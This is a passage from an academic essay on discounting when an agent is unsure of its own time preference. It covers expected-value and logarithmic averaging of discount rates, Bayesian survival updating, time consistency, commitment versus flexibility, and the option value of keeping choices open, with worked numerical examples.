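Buchholz calls Gollier and Weitzman's reweighting rather ad hoc, and Traeger (2012), in *What's the Rate?*, objects that probabilities adjusted separately for each date can support almost any discounting formula. That objection seems too strong, because the adjustment follows from the expected-utility test and is not chosen freely. Traeger's explanation of the falling and rising rates is still useful. Uncertain economic growth produces the falling rate by making a sure payoff in the far future more valuable. The rising rate comes from uncertainty about the investment's return, which makes the investment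 more attractive on average because good outcomes compound. Freeman (2010), in *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proves that Gollier's original rule can lead even a risk-neutral planner to reject projects that raise expected utility.

### Pure time preference has no capital market

Little of this solution carries over to an agent that is unsure of its pure time preference. Gollier and Weitzman assume that people have the same known utility function, including the same pure time preference, in every scenario. If the pure rate differs between scenarios, so does the utility function. Multiplying any one of these functions by a positive number doesn't change the choices it implies, so the agent has to fix a common unit before it can average their marginal utilities. There is also no asset that turns utility now into utility later at the agent's pure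 rate, so the condition that made the two formulas agree does not hold.

The arithmetic does carry over. At long delays, the lowest possible rate dominates if the agent matches the units now, and the highest dominates if it matches them at the date of the reward.

Compared with a view that weights all dates equally, an impatient view might give less weight to the future, so that the two views' units match now, or more weight to the present, so that they match later. Both descriptions imply the same choices, so we cannot tell from an agent's behaviour under either view which is right. Someone unsure of her own time preference might settle the question by asking whether a pleasure today would matter equally to her whichever type she turned out to be. It seems natural to assume that it would, but her choices do not establish it.

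Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, applies his rule to pure time preference by giving present welfare the same weight under every candidate rate. He thinks the right pure rate lies somewhere between zero and very roughly 1 percent a year, and that nobody really knows where. His prior density is zero at a rate of zero and rises in proportion to the rate. His assumptions imply that the expected discounted damage from climate change is finite, although he concludes that it is infinite. The average weight on year t shrinks like 1/t², while expected damage in his climate model grows only like ln t. The total would be infinite if the prior density at a rate of zero were positive, however small.

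### When the doubt is about which rate is right

In philosophy, normative uncertainty is uncertainty about what one ought to value. *Why Maximize Expected Choice Worthiness?* gives the example of a government that knows every effect of a carbon tax on present and future people but not how to weigh future people's welfare against present people's.

The agent could maximise expected value, treating each moral view like a possible state of the world. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) defends this rule for views whose values share a common unit. The agent could instead follow the view in which it has the highest credence, or degree of belief. Or it could rescale the views so that the values each one assigns to the available options have the same variance, and then maximise expected value. *Moral Uncertainty* favours this method for views that have no common unit.

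The agent with two possible yearly discount factors, 0.95 and 0.5, chooses between 10 units of utility at date 1 and 16 at date 3. To compare how much influence each rule gives the patient view, the table lists, for each rule, the credence in that view above which the agent waits for the 16 units, first for these dates and then with both rewards ten years later.

| Rule | Dates 1 and 3 | Dates 11 and 13 |
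|---|---|---|
| Expected value, units matched at date 0 | 42% | 0.12% |
| Expected value, units matched at the later reward | 83% | 83% |
| Most credible view | 50% | 50% |
| Equal variance | 50% | 50% |

The patient view comes to dominate only in the first row. As before, the wrong choice loses 4.2 units on the patient view and 3 on the impatient one. After ten more years of delay, these losses shrink to 2.5 and 0.003 units. A credence of about one in 860 in the patient view is then enough to determine the choice. An official who used this rule for a sea wall would be basing what she does for people in the distant future on a moral view she thinks is almost certainly false.

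Following the most credible view avoids this, but it ignores how much is at stake on each view. It also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. An official with 40 percent credence in a pure rate of zero and 20 percent in each of 2, 3 and 4 percent would not discount at all, although she thinks some discounting is probably right. With the exponential prior that produces Sozou's hyperbola, the most probable rate is also zero.

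Equalising the variance removes the problem of units, since any rescaling of a view cancels out. With only two options, it amounts to following the more credible view. With more than two, the result depends on which options the agent includes. Adding the option of receiving nothing, which is never best on either view, raises the credence needed for waiting from 50 to 67 percent. That is hard to justify if nothing else about the choice has changed.

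An agent that can divide its resources could instead split them among the views it finds plausible. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor torn between global health charities and charities that benefit future generations. One proposal is that she give 60 percent of her donations to the first and 40 percent to the second. If the shares match her credences, a view she thinks unlikely gets little money, however much value it places on the future. But an official who builds 40 percent of a sea wall cannot expect 40 percent of the protection.

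The official may also expect her moral views to change. Millner shows that planners who allow for this all agree on the long-run discount rate, whatever theory each now holds. Suppose an official holds either the patient or the impatient view, and each year has a one in 40 chance of switching to the other. If she discounts each year by the factor she expects to endorse when it comes, her yearly factor at long delays is about 0.927, whichever view she starts with. This is slightly less patient than the patient view, because she might abandon that view at any time. Jaakkola and Millner, in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy*, find that allowing for such changes greatly reduces disagreement about the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more tonne. These results don't settle whether an official *should* give weight to views she merely expects to adopt, since she might expect to adopt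 one because of fatigue or political pressure rather than a better argument.

### Averages that are not linear

An agent could also apply a function φ to a plan's value under each possible discount factor before averaging. Pennesi considers the case where φ is the logarithm. With two equally likely factors, the agent then ranks plans by the product of their two values. For the agent with factors of 0.95 and 0.5, the early reward scores 9.5 × 5 = 47.5 and the late one 13.7 × 2 = 27.4, so it takes the early reward, whereas it would wait under linear averaging.

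Delaying both rewards equally multiplies both products by the same number, so the agent's choice never reverses. The agent no longer shows diminishing impatience, although it is as unsure of its discount factor as before. It discounts single rewards exponentially, by the geometric mean of its two factors, which is 0.69. The problem of units is also gone, because rescaling the values under one factor multiplies both products by the same number. To wait for the later reward, the agent would need a credence of 71 percent in the patient factor, however distant the two rewards were.

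But the logarithm makes the choice depend on what else the agent will receive. Suppose it gets 100 units at date 0 whatever it chooses. The products are then 109.5 × 105 = 11,498 for the early reward and 113.7 × 102 = 11,599 for the late one, so it waits. This seems a serious defect, because the 100 units are irrelevant to how patient the agent ought to be. A second defect is that if the discount factor has any chance of being zero, every plan that gives rewards only later has a product of zero, and the agent can't choose between such plans.

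*On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (Deng, Yu and Zhang, 2023) uses the same approach from the theory of ambiguity, which concerns choice when the probabilities are uncertain. It applies the approach both to a group whose members have different discount rates and to one person unsure of her own. A φ that flattens as values rise makes the agent favour plans that do reasonably well under every rate, which gives the higher rates more influence. In the extreme case, the agent judges each plan by the rate that gives it the lowest value, which in this model is the highest rate.

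Their result concerns gains. For a distant loss, the worst possible rate is the lowest, because it shrinks the loss least. With possible rates of 1 and 5 percent, an agent that assumes the worst rate would count a gain of 100 units in 200 years as 0.005 units now and a loss of 100 units as 13.5. Extreme caution about the discount rate would therefore make it neglect distant benefits and work hard to prevent distant harms.

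### One doubtful agent and a divided group

A couple like Constantine and Patience discounts in the same way as one agent that is unsure of its discount factor, so some theorems about groups apply to both. One widely used condition, unanimity, requires a group to prefer one plan to another whenever all its members do. A single agent has good reason to accept the equivalent condition, which requires it to prefer one plan to another now if it would do so whatever it learned about its own patience.

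An agent that discounts by its average factor violates this condition. Suppose a plan gains 50 units now, loses 145 next year and gains 100 the year after. It is worth 2.5 units with a factor of either 0.95 or 0.5, so both types would accept it. With the average factor of 0.725, it is worth −2.6, and the agent would reject it. If the agent averaged the discount functions instead, it would value the plan at 2.5 and accept it.

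Deng and colleagues cite a general result by Chambers and Echenique (2018): a single constant rate that all members of a group can endorse must be the rate of one member. They also cite Jackson and Yariv, who showed that rules which respect unanimity and take account of different rates are generally time-inconsistent. An agent that doubts its own rate faces the same dilemma. It can use one of its possible rates and ignore the others, or it can give weight to several and risk departing from its own plans. Unanimity does not require linear averaging, though, since the logarithmic rule also satisfies it.

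People who discount at different rates can gain by dividing rewards according to their patience. *Collective Investment Decision Making with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* studies groups that allocate resources efficiently among their members, and finds that such groups should not discount exponentially even if every member does. Suppose a patient woman and an impatient man, with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.5, jointly own 10 units at date 1 and 16 at date 3. If they split each reward equally, her share is worth 11.6 to her now and his is worth 3.5 to him. If he takes the whole early reward and she takes the whole late one, her share is worth 13.7 and his is worth 5, so both gain. An agent unsure of its type cannot trade in this way, because only one of the two types exists. It can match the reward to its type only by finding out which type it is before it has to choose.

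## Does the agent keep to its plans, and when does it bind itself?

An agent that averages over several possible discount rates may prefer the later of two distant rewards, even though it would choose the earlier one if both were closer. This doesn't necessarily mean it will break a plan, because what it learns while waiting may change the probabilities it assigns to those rates. Whether it keeps to its plans, and whether it has any reason to bind itself, depends on what it learns.

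### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates three properties that earlier work often treated as one. An agent's preferences are stationary if, at any one date, adding the same delay to two rewards never changes which one it prefers. They are time invariant if they don't depend on the calendar date, so that the agent answers "10 units now or 16 in two years?" the same way every year. They are time consistent if the agent ranks two rewards with fixed dates the same way whenever it considers them.

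Any two of time invariance, time consistency and stationarity imply the third. Suppose an agent is time invariant and time consistent, and in year 0 is indifferent between 10 units in year 5 and 12 in year 7. By time invariance, in year 1 it will be indifferent between 10 units in year 6 and 12 in year 8. By time consistency, it must already be indifferent between those two in year 0. Adding a year to both delays therefore leaves the agent indifferent, so its preferences are stationary. The same reasoning works for the other two pairs.

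A mixture discount function is not stationary, so an agent that uses one must give up either time invariance or time consistency. Giving up time invariance is no great loss. A woman may prefer one bottle of wine on her birthday to two bottles the next day, but prefer two bottles two days after her birthday to one bottle the day after it. Her preferences are not stationary, but she never changes her mind about which day the wine should come. The philosopher Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency and none in stationarity.

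In most experiments on impatience, people answer all the questions on one day, so the experiments can test only stationarity, which means that delaying both payments equally doesn't change the choice between them. Halevy questioned economics students twice. They first chose between $100 at once and a slightly different sum a week later, and then between the same amounts with both payments delayed by four weeks. Four weeks later, they made the second choice again, now between $100 at once and a sum a week later. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 answered exactly the same way both times, and 15 of those 56 had non-stationary preferences. Another 25 had stationary preferences on the first day but still changed their answers. Only three students were both more impatient about immediate payments than about later ones and time invariant, meaning that they made the same choices about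 immediate payments on both days. Standard models of present bias assume this combination. The test was narrow, with a one-week delay and a premium of at most $10, but the results are a good reason not to infer broken plans from a discount rate that falls with delay.

### Survival is evidence about a hazard

The agent with two possible yearly discount factors, 0.95 and 0.5, must choose between 10 units at date 1 and 16 at date 3. At date 0 it values them at 7.25 and 7.86, so it plans to wait.

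Suppose that the factors are chances of surviving each year. Reaching date 1 is then evidence that the agent's yearly chance is 95 percent rather than 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the patient factor rises from 0.5 to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or about 0.655. The agent now values the later reward at 16 × (0.655 × 0.95² + 0.345 × 0.5²) = 10.84 and keeps to its plan. With its original probabilities, it would have valued the later reward at only 9.22 and taken the 10.

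| Date and probability of the factor 0.95 | 10 at date 1 | 16 at date 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date 0, 50% | 7.25 | 7.86 | Wait |
| Date 1, still 50% | 10 | 9.22 | Take the 10 |
| Date 1, 66% after surviving | 10 | 10.84 | Wait |

For the surviving agent, the later reward is worth 8.4 percent more than the earlier one at both dates. Once the agent has lasted s years, its chance of lasting t more is D(s + t)/D(s), by the rule for conditional probability. Its new weights are therefore its old ones divided by D(s), so it ranks any two plans in the same order as before.

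The agent's preferences violate time invariance. Given a choice between 10 units now and 16 in two years, it would take the 10 at date 0 but wait for the 16 if it got the same offer at date 1. An observer might call the agent fickle, even though it has never departed from a plan.

The gamma family gives a general formula. Surviving for s years has probability e^(−λs) at hazard λ, so Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by that factor. A gamma prior with mean k and shape n then becomes another gamma density with the same shape, proportional to λ^(n−1)e^(−λ(n/k + s)). Its mean is

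k_s = k/(1 + ks/n).

From then on the agent discounts by (1 + k_s t/n)^(−n), the same type of curve with a lower starting rate. In Halevy's model of ageing, the same formula holds for a person's unknown frailty if one replaces s with the integral of the ageing factor e^(bt) up to her present age.

With an exponential prior (n = 1) and a mean hazard of 5 percent a year, the expected hazard falls to 2.5 percent if the agent survives 20 years. Suppose the agent can have 10 units in year 20 or 14 in year 30. At the start, it values these at 5 and 5.6, so it plans to wait. In year 20, it values them at 10 and 14/1.25 = 11.2, so it still waits. If it had kept its original hyperbolic discount function, it would have valued the later reward at 14/1.5 = 9.3 and taken the 10 units.

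Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, build this conditioning into the value that a learning program assigns to its situation, so the program's best action can depend on both where it is and how long it has lasted.

In the 2005 paper on diminishing impatience, Halevy proves that a person who updates by Bayes' rule is time consistent if and only if her *pure* time preference is exponential, whatever the hazard. The proof considers someone who spreads a fixed stock of goods over a lifetime of unknown length. Let s(u) be her chance of being alive at date u, and P(u) the weight that pure time preference gives to a delay of u. At date 0 she plans her consumption so that s(u)P(u) times the marginal utility of consumption is the same at every date u. If she plans again at date t, she uses s(u)/s(t) and P(u − t) instead. The two plans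 agree only if P(u)/P(u − t) is the same for every later date u. This condition doesn't involve the survival chances, and only an exponential P satisfies it.

The same reasoning applies to promises. Suppose a fifth of all promises are worthless and the listener has no pure time preference. Someone promises her a choice between 10 units in a week and 12 in two weeks. She values these at 8 and 9.6, so she plans to wait for the 12. When the 10 units become available after a week, she knows the promise was good, so she compares 10 with 12 and still waits. The 15 students in Halevy's experiment who were consistent without being stationary may have reasoned like this. Eight were more impatient about the first week than about the later one, as if they expected to trust the experimenter more after four weeks. The other seven were less impatient about the first week, perhaps because they thought they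 might miss classes late in the term.

### When the passing of time teaches nothing

Now suppose the agent is certain to survive but unsure about its own taste for early rewards, or about which discount rate is right. It would have reached date 1 under either factor, so it learns nothing about which one applies by getting there. Without other evidence, it still gives each factor a probability of one half, and it takes the 10 units it had planned to leave alone. Judged from date 0, it loses 7.86 − 7.25 = 0.61 units by switching.

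As Halevy reports, the economist Omar Azfar showed in 1999 that someone with a constant but unknown hazard discounts at a falling rate and still chooses consistently, whereas the framework that Weitzman uses, with a constant but unknown discount rate, leads to inconsistent choices. The two agents have the same discount function at date 0, and they differ later only because the one facing the hazard learns about it from having survived.

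The agent that is unsure of its taste could copy the survivor. Each year it would multiply the probability of each discount factor by the factor itself, then rescale the results to add up to 1. It would then give the patient factor a weight of 0.66 at date 1 and keep to its plan. Pennesi proves that this rule guarantees time consistency. But after ten years the weight on the patient factor would be 0.998, although the agent would have gained no evidence that it is patient.

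The rule makes more sense as a choice of units. By date 1, a unit is worth 0.95 of a date-0 unit under one factor and 0.5 under the other, so an agent that goes on matching the units of the two possibilities at date 0 ends up with exactly these weights. An agent that keeps its weights at one half instead matches the units again at each new date. An agent can therefore stay consistent by always treating one date as special. Millner (2018) similarly concludes that groups whose members discount at different rates can choose consistently if they give up time invariance.

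That would be awkward for an official deciding about a sea wall. Her successor might share all her moral doubts and still disagree with her, only because the successor took office and matched the units ten years later. If the successor instead adopts her date, they will agree, but it is hard to see why the year she took office should affect what they owe people in the next century.

Evidence about a person's circumstances does not always restore consistency either, as an example in Pennesi's paper shows. A person thinks that three states of the world are equally likely, with discount factors of 10/12, 0 and 9/10. By date 1 she will learn whether the third state holds. At date 0 she considers whether, if it doesn't, she would rather have 1 unit at date 1 or 1.2 units at date 2. Valued from date 0, both rewards are worth nothing in the second state. In the first state they are worth 10/12 and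 1.2 × (10/12)², which are equal, so she is indifferent.

At date 1 she learns that the third state does not hold, and Bayes' rule gives the other two a probability of one half each. The early reward is now immediate and worth 1 in both. The later one is worth 1.2 × ½ × 10/12 = 0.5, so she strongly prefers the early reward. Her probabilities are correct. If a factor of 0 had meant death, being alive at date 1 would have ruled that state out and she would still be indifferent. But here a factor of 0 means extreme impatience, which being alive does not rule out, and it affects her choice far more once a reward is immediate.

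### Changing one's mind about a late reward

Dasgupta and Maskin argue that an agent can reverse its choice over time and still be consistent. In their model, the agent does not know exactly when a reward will arrive. For example, a blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later. Either fruit may ripen early, and crows may get to it first.

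Suppose, with invented figures, that the raspberries are worth 10 units and due to ripen in four hours, and the blackberries are worth 13 and due in eight. Judged from the start, each fruit has a 10 percent chance of ripening in each hour before it is due. The crows arrive at a constant rate of 0.12 an hour. At the start, the blackberries have an expected value of 7.7 and the raspberries 6.9, so the bird watches the blackberries. If nothing has ripened or disappeared after three and a half hours, the expected values are 9.3 for the blackberries and 9.4 for the raspberries, and the bird should switch. Much of the blackberries' initial value came from the chance that they would ripen well before the eight hours were up, and part of that chance has gone.

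The bird could have planned from the start to watch the blackberries and change bushes if nothing had ripened by then. It would gain nothing by preventing itself from switching.

Dasgupta and Maskin contrast this with Sozou's unknown hazard, which in their view implies that an agent grows more determined to wait as time passes, because its expected hazard falls. They seem to overstate the point, since the agent already allowed for this fall when it made its plan. In the running example, the later reward is better by 8.4 percent at both dates, so the agent is equally determined at both. They are right that an unknown hazard cannot explain people who abandon their plans, such as savers who put money aside for Christmas and spend it in the summer.

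Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, proves this for a wide class of models. Suppose that an agent discounts only because it may not receive a reward, and that the chance p(t) of receiving it starts at 1 and falls steadily towards 0 as its date t moves further away. If the agent survives to date d, its chances of getting rewards at later dates t and u rise by the same proportion, to p(t)/p(d) and p(u)/p(d). An agent that maximises expected utility then ranks the rewards as it did before, so hazards cannot explain true inconsistency in such an agent.

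In Saito's theorem, the agent's attitude to risk must explain why it breaks its plans. Many people choose a smaller, safer prize over a larger, riskier one when the chances are high, but choose the larger prize when both chances shrink in proportion. Economists call this the common ratio effect. Two distant rewards are both unlikely to arrive, so someone with this attitude prefers the larger one. As the dates approach, both chances rise, and the person switches to the smaller, safer reward, which is also the earlier one. Saito shows that, in continuous time, people discount hyperbolically and break their plans if and only if they have this attitude to risk.

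Saito names Dasgupta and Maskin's model as the only exception he knows of. He calls the behaviour in it dynamically inconsistent and they do not, because he and they disagree about what counts as keeping a plan. The bird's ranking of the two bushes changes only because it gets new information, and it could have included that change in its plan. Dasgupta and Maskin's description is therefore better for judging whether the bird has a reason to bind itself.

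Real pigeons sometimes bind themselves. In experiments that Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green began in 1972, pigeons chose between a small early portion of food and a larger late one, and could change their choice later. They could also peck a key that removed the chance to change. Few pigeons used the key often at first, and most that came to use it regularly had often switched from the large portion to the small one in earlier rounds. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that pigeons evolved an urge to switch that helps when food may arrive early. In the laboratory, food came on a fixed schedule, so switching only got them less food, and some learned to use the key to prevent it.

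### Naive and sophisticated agents

An agent may or may not foresee that its weights will change for no good reason. A naive agent expects its later selves to follow its present plan. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a smoker who can quit at some cost before a certain date, or never quit and die painfully. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of quitting is 1 now and grows by 65 percent a year, and that the smoker discounts a cost t years away by 1/(1 + t). Quitting has a discounted cost of 1 today, 1.65/2 = 0.82 in a year and 2.72/3 = 0.91 in two years, so he decides to quit next year. Next year all the costs are 65 percent higher, so waiting a year still looks best, and he keeps putting it off and never quits.

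The result changes if his hyperbolic discounting comes from an unknown hazard, such as the chance that some unrelated accident will kill him first. After a year his expected hazard has halved, and he discounts by 1/(1 + t/2). Waiting another year to quit would now have a discounted disutility of 1.65/1.5 = 1.10, compared with 1 for quitting at once, so he quits on schedule.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give the exact condition for an agent to be safe from such traps in every environment. They allow the discount function to change with the agent's age. If d_k(t) is the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at date t, the agent is time consistent if and only if, for every age k, there is a number α_k such that

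d_k(t) = α_k × d_1(t) for all dates t from k onwards.

The weights may change with age, but only by a common factor. If they depend on the delay alone, only exponential discounting meets this condition. An agent with a known last date also meets it, because it gives every date before the last a weight of 1 at every age. In the running example, surviving to date 1 multiplies all the later weights by 1/0.725, so the agent with an unknown hazard meets it too. The agent that keeps its probabilities at one half does not, because it gives date 3 about 68 percent of the weight of date 1 when it makes its plan, but only 58 percent when date 1 arrives.

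An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead also fails the condition. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that cares only about the current step and the next. It can collect a single reward, which is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At every step it prefers to wait for the slightly larger reward at the next one, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter would eventually take the reward. But small departures from the condition, such as rounding errors in a discount factor, do little harm. Judged by the agent's original weights, the loss is at most about the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at successive ages.

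A sophisticated agent predicts what its later selves will do and treats them as other players in a game. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent's first self gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3. It can take 4 units at step 1, which it values at 8. Or it can take 1 unit at step 1 and let its second self choose between 3 units at step 2 and 1 unit at step 2 followed by 3 at step 3. Including the unit from step 1, the first self values the first of these outcomes at 5 and the second at 9.

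A naive agent takes the 1 unit, expecting the outcome worth 9. But its second self gives weights of 3 and 1 to steps 2 and 3, so it values the quick option at 9 and the slow one at 6. It takes the quick option, and the first self ends up with a value of 5. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 4 units immediately, for a value of 8. If it could bind its second self, it would get a value of 9, so binding would add 1 to the value it gets.

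Lattimore and Hutter prove that such games always have an equilibrium, meaning a plan that no self would gain by leaving if the others kept to it. A game can have several equilibria, and the agent that looks one step ahead has two. In one, its selves collect the reward at every odd step, so the first self takes 1/2. In the other, they collect it at every even step, so the first self waits and the second takes 2/3, knowing that if it waited, the third would wait too. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the selves will follow, and Lattimore and Hutter count this as another reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

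The approach also requires the agent to know exactly how its weights will change. This is hardest to predict for the agents that need to do so here, those unsure of their own time preference. Such an agent may not know whether it will always give each discount factor a probability of one half or eventually settle on one of them.

### What binding is worth

In the running example, the sophisticated agent that expects to keep its probabilities at one half knows that it will take the 10 units, so it would give up as much as 0.61 units at date 0 to make itself wait. A naive agent would give up nothing, because it expects to wait without being bound. An agent with an unknown hazard would also give up nothing, because it correctly expects to wait.

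If the agent binds itself, its later self loses 10 − 9.22 = 0.78 units by that self's own valuation. Nothing happened between the two dates, so neither self knows more than the other, and it is not obvious that the earlier self's preference should prevail. This problem is more familiar in politics. *Being serious about non-commitment* points out that a later decision-maker, whether the same person or a successor, will not carry out the original plan unless the first one has found a way to commit her. An official who legally commits her successors to a sea wall imposes her weights on people who may have equally good reasons for theirs.

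Binding also has a practical drawback, because an agent that binds itself can't respond to what it learns afterwards. Suppose there is a chance that the agent will face an emergency at date 1 that doubles the utility of the early reward, from 10 units to 20. If it binds itself to wait, its plan is still worth 7.86. If it stays free, it will take the early reward whether or not there is an emergency. Staying free is then better if the chance of an emergency is above 8.4 percent.

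A partial restriction can do better than complete freedom or complete commitment. Suppose taking the early reward carries a penalty of 1 unit. After the penalty, the early reward is worth 9 in a normal year and 19 in an emergency, while waiting is worth 9.22, so the agent will wait unless there is an emergency. With a 10 percent chance of an emergency, this plan is worth 8.45 at date 0, compared with 7.98 for complete freedom and 7.86 for complete commitment.

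Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos analysed this trade-off in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). In their model, a person divides her income between spending c and saving k. Before she knows her needs, she wants to maximise θu(c) + w(k), where u and w are the utilities of spending and saving, and θ is a taste shock that is high when spending is urgent. When she chooses, she will maximise θu(c) + βw(k) instead, with β below 1. Dividing by θ multiplies the weight on savings by 1/θ, so a taste shock works like a change in patience. She therefore expects her patience to vary with θ, which she accepts, and to be reduced by β, which she doesn't. Because only she will observe θ, she cannot bind herself to a rule that depends on it, and can only remove some of her later options in advance.

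They found that the best restriction always includes a minimum level of saving, and they worked out when no other restriction is needed. As an invented example, suppose both utilities are logarithmic, income is 100, β is one half, and θ is either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. She would like to spend 33 if her needs are low and 60 if they are high, but without a restriction she will spend 50 or 75. If she fixes her spending in advance, the best single amount is 50, which is already better than no restriction. Requiring her to save at least 40 is better still. She then spends 50 when her needs are low and 60 when they are high, so the rule prevents the worst overspending but still lets her spend more when she needs to.

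People do not often bind themselves. Halevy cites field studies in which 11 percent of smokers accepted a savings account that would penalise them for not quitting, and 35 percent of workers chose a pay scheme with a built-in commitment. Those who refused may have been consistent, naive, or unwilling to give up flexibility, and the figures do not show which.

### Contracts that look like a cure for weak will

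An agent whose discount factor changes at random can also show the choice reversals that psychologists report without being inconsistent. Chatterjee and Garrett give an example in which each period's factor is 0.4 with a probability of 75 percent and 0.9 otherwise, and the agent learns it only when the period begins. If the agent can have 50 units now or 100 in the next period, it takes the 50 whenever its present factor is 0.4, because the later reward is then worth only 40. If both rewards are further off, it doesn't yet know which factor will apply, so it uses the average of 0.525. It then values the later reward at 52.5 for every 50 of the earlier one and prefers to wait.

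The agent seems patient about the future and impatient about the present, but it would refuse an offer to bind itself to waiting. If it chooses after learning its discount factor, it gets 50 in three cases out of four and the equivalent of 90 in the fourth, for an average of 60.

Chatterjee and Garrett then let lenders compete for such a borrower. Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi had found that lenders offer present-biased borrowers a contract with good terms for early repayment and heavy penalties for late repayment. The borrowers expect to repay early but then don't. Chatterjee and Garrett obtain a similar contract with a time-consistent borrower, although economists usually take such contracts as a sign that lenders exploit weak self-control. Their contract offers late consumption on good terms and early consumption on worse ones, and the borrower takes the early option after an impatient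 draw and pays the penalty.

This happens even if the borrower's beliefs about his future patience are correct. Competition makes lenders offer the contract he values most when he signs. A patient draw raises the weight on everything that comes after it, so a good contract delivers more utility after patient draws. But the lender cannot see the borrower's draw, and an impatient borrower would claim to be patient to get the better terms. The contract prevents this by making the patient option pay out late, when an impatient borrower cares little about it. The penalty for early consumption therefore helps to separate patient from impatient borrowers, and would exist even if nobody were weak-willed.

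The two explanations lead to different views about regulation. If the borrower is present-biased, he borrows too much and repays too late by the standard of his long-run preferences, and a limit on penalties might help him. If he is consistent and has correct beliefs, he already has the best contract he could get from a lender who breaks even and can't observe his patience. A regulator would face the same limits, so it could not improve on that contract. If he is consistent but overestimates his future patience, Chatterjee and Garrett find that he consumes too late, since lenders design the contract for the more patient person he expects to be.

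In the model, each draw of the borrower's impatience is independent of the last. A borrower with one lasting but unknown factor would learn from each draw, and his contract might look different. Still, the example weakens the common inference that someone who signs a contract penalising early spending is trying to restrain a later self. He may only be paying for the freedom to spend early if he turns out to be impatient.

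## When does it pay to keep options open?

An agent that is unsure how patient it is gains from delaying a choice only if it might learn more about its discount factor before it has to choose, and what it learns could change its choice. Otherwise this gain, called the option value of leaving the choice open, is zero, however unsure the agent is.

### What the option is worth

The agent whose yearly discount factor is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.5 can fix its choice just before date 1 or leave it open. The table gives each reward's value in units of utility at date 1, when the late reward is still two years away.

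| What the agent does | Patient type | Impatient type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the 10 units at date 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixes the 16 units at date 3 | 14.44 | 4 | 9.22 |
| Learns its type, then chooses | 14.44 | 10 | 12.22 |

If the agent must commit before learning its type, its best choice is the early reward of 10 units. Learning its type first raises the expected value by 2.22 units, because there is an even chance that the agent will turn out to be patient and gain 4.44 by waiting. If it keeps the choice open but learns nothing, it still takes the 10 units, so it gains nothing from the delay in choosing. With a probability q of learning its type, an open choice is worth 12.22q + 10(1 − q), or 10 + 2.22q, so the agent should give up at most 2.22q units to keep the choice open.

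A weak hint about the agent's type may be worthless because it can't change what the agent does. The agent should wait for the late reward only if it is more than 57 percent confident of being patient. A hint that is right 55 percent of the time never makes it that confident, so the agent gains nothing from it. A hint that is right 80 percent of the time is worth 1.18 units.

The amount of doubt about the discount factor is a poor guide to the option value. If an agent's factor is either 0.80 or 0.99, a unit a year forever could be worth 5 units to it or 100. But both factors are above the break-even value of 0.79, so the agent would wait in either case, and learning the true factor has no value for this choice. If the factor is either 0.78 or 0.80, the better choice depends on which it is, but the option is worth only 0.12 units because the agent loses little by choosing wrongly in either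 case.

The figure of 2.22 depends on treating a unit at date 1 as worth the same to both types. If a unit at date 0 is worth the same to both instead, the late reward becomes the better one to commit to, and learning first adds 1.50 units. Keeping the option open has some value under any choice of units, as long as each type has some chance of being the real one and the two would choose differently.

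### Seeing doubt in a choice of menus

A person's doubts about her *future* tastes can show up in which options she keeps, before she makes a final choice. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus, which are sets of options from which a person will later pick one. Someone who knows what she will want values a menu exactly as much as its best item. Kreps assumed only that a person likes a menu at least as much as any smaller menu it contains, so she may strictly prefer two options together to either one alone.

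He also assumed that if adding some options to a menu brings no gain, adding them after the menu has grown brings no gain either. A person who meets these conditions chooses between menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes and scored each menu by adding up the value of its best item under each taste. For an agent unsure of its patience, the tastes on the list are its possible discount factors.

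Many different lists of possible future tastes can fit the same choices in Kreps's framework. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini largely removed this ambiguity in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) by letting menus contain lotteries. Choices between such menus reveal which future tastes a person considers possible, but not how likely she thinks each one is.

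In the running example, suppose an observer doubles the patient type's utilities and cuts its probability from one half to one quarter, then multiplies the impatient type's utilities by two thirds and raises its probability to three quarters. Every menu keeps the same value, so the agent's choices between menus can't show whether it thinks patience is as likely as impatience or only a third as likely. The same problem of units arises when an agent averages its discount functions.

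### Doubt about patience alone

Higashi and colleagues studied how a person chooses between menus when she is sure of all her tastes except her patience. In their model, each item on a menu combines immediate consumption with a menu for the next period. This can describe saving, using a durable good or searching for a job. The person picks a menu in period 0. In period 1 she learns her current discount factor, α, and chooses an item. She then moves to the next menu, where she will draw a new α from the same distribution.

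The first axioms are conventional. The agent can rank all menus, her ranking has no sudden jumps, and she cares about present consumption. Mixing each of two fixed plans with the same third plan, in the same proportions, doesn't change which she prefers. She also doesn't mind whether a coin toss between two menus happens before she chooses or after she has decided what to take from each.

Another axiom requires her to rank next period's menus as she would rank them today, if present consumption is the same. Her beliefs about future factors therefore never change, whatever she has drawn. The agent in the running example doesn't fit this model, because it has one lasting factor and would learn it from a single draw.

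The last two axioms concern flexibility. Under the first, she never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it. This rules out people who would rather have a temptation removed, like the overspender described by Amador and colleagues. Under the second, she gains nothing from an extra item if the menu already has one that is at least as good both in present consumption and in what it leaves for later.

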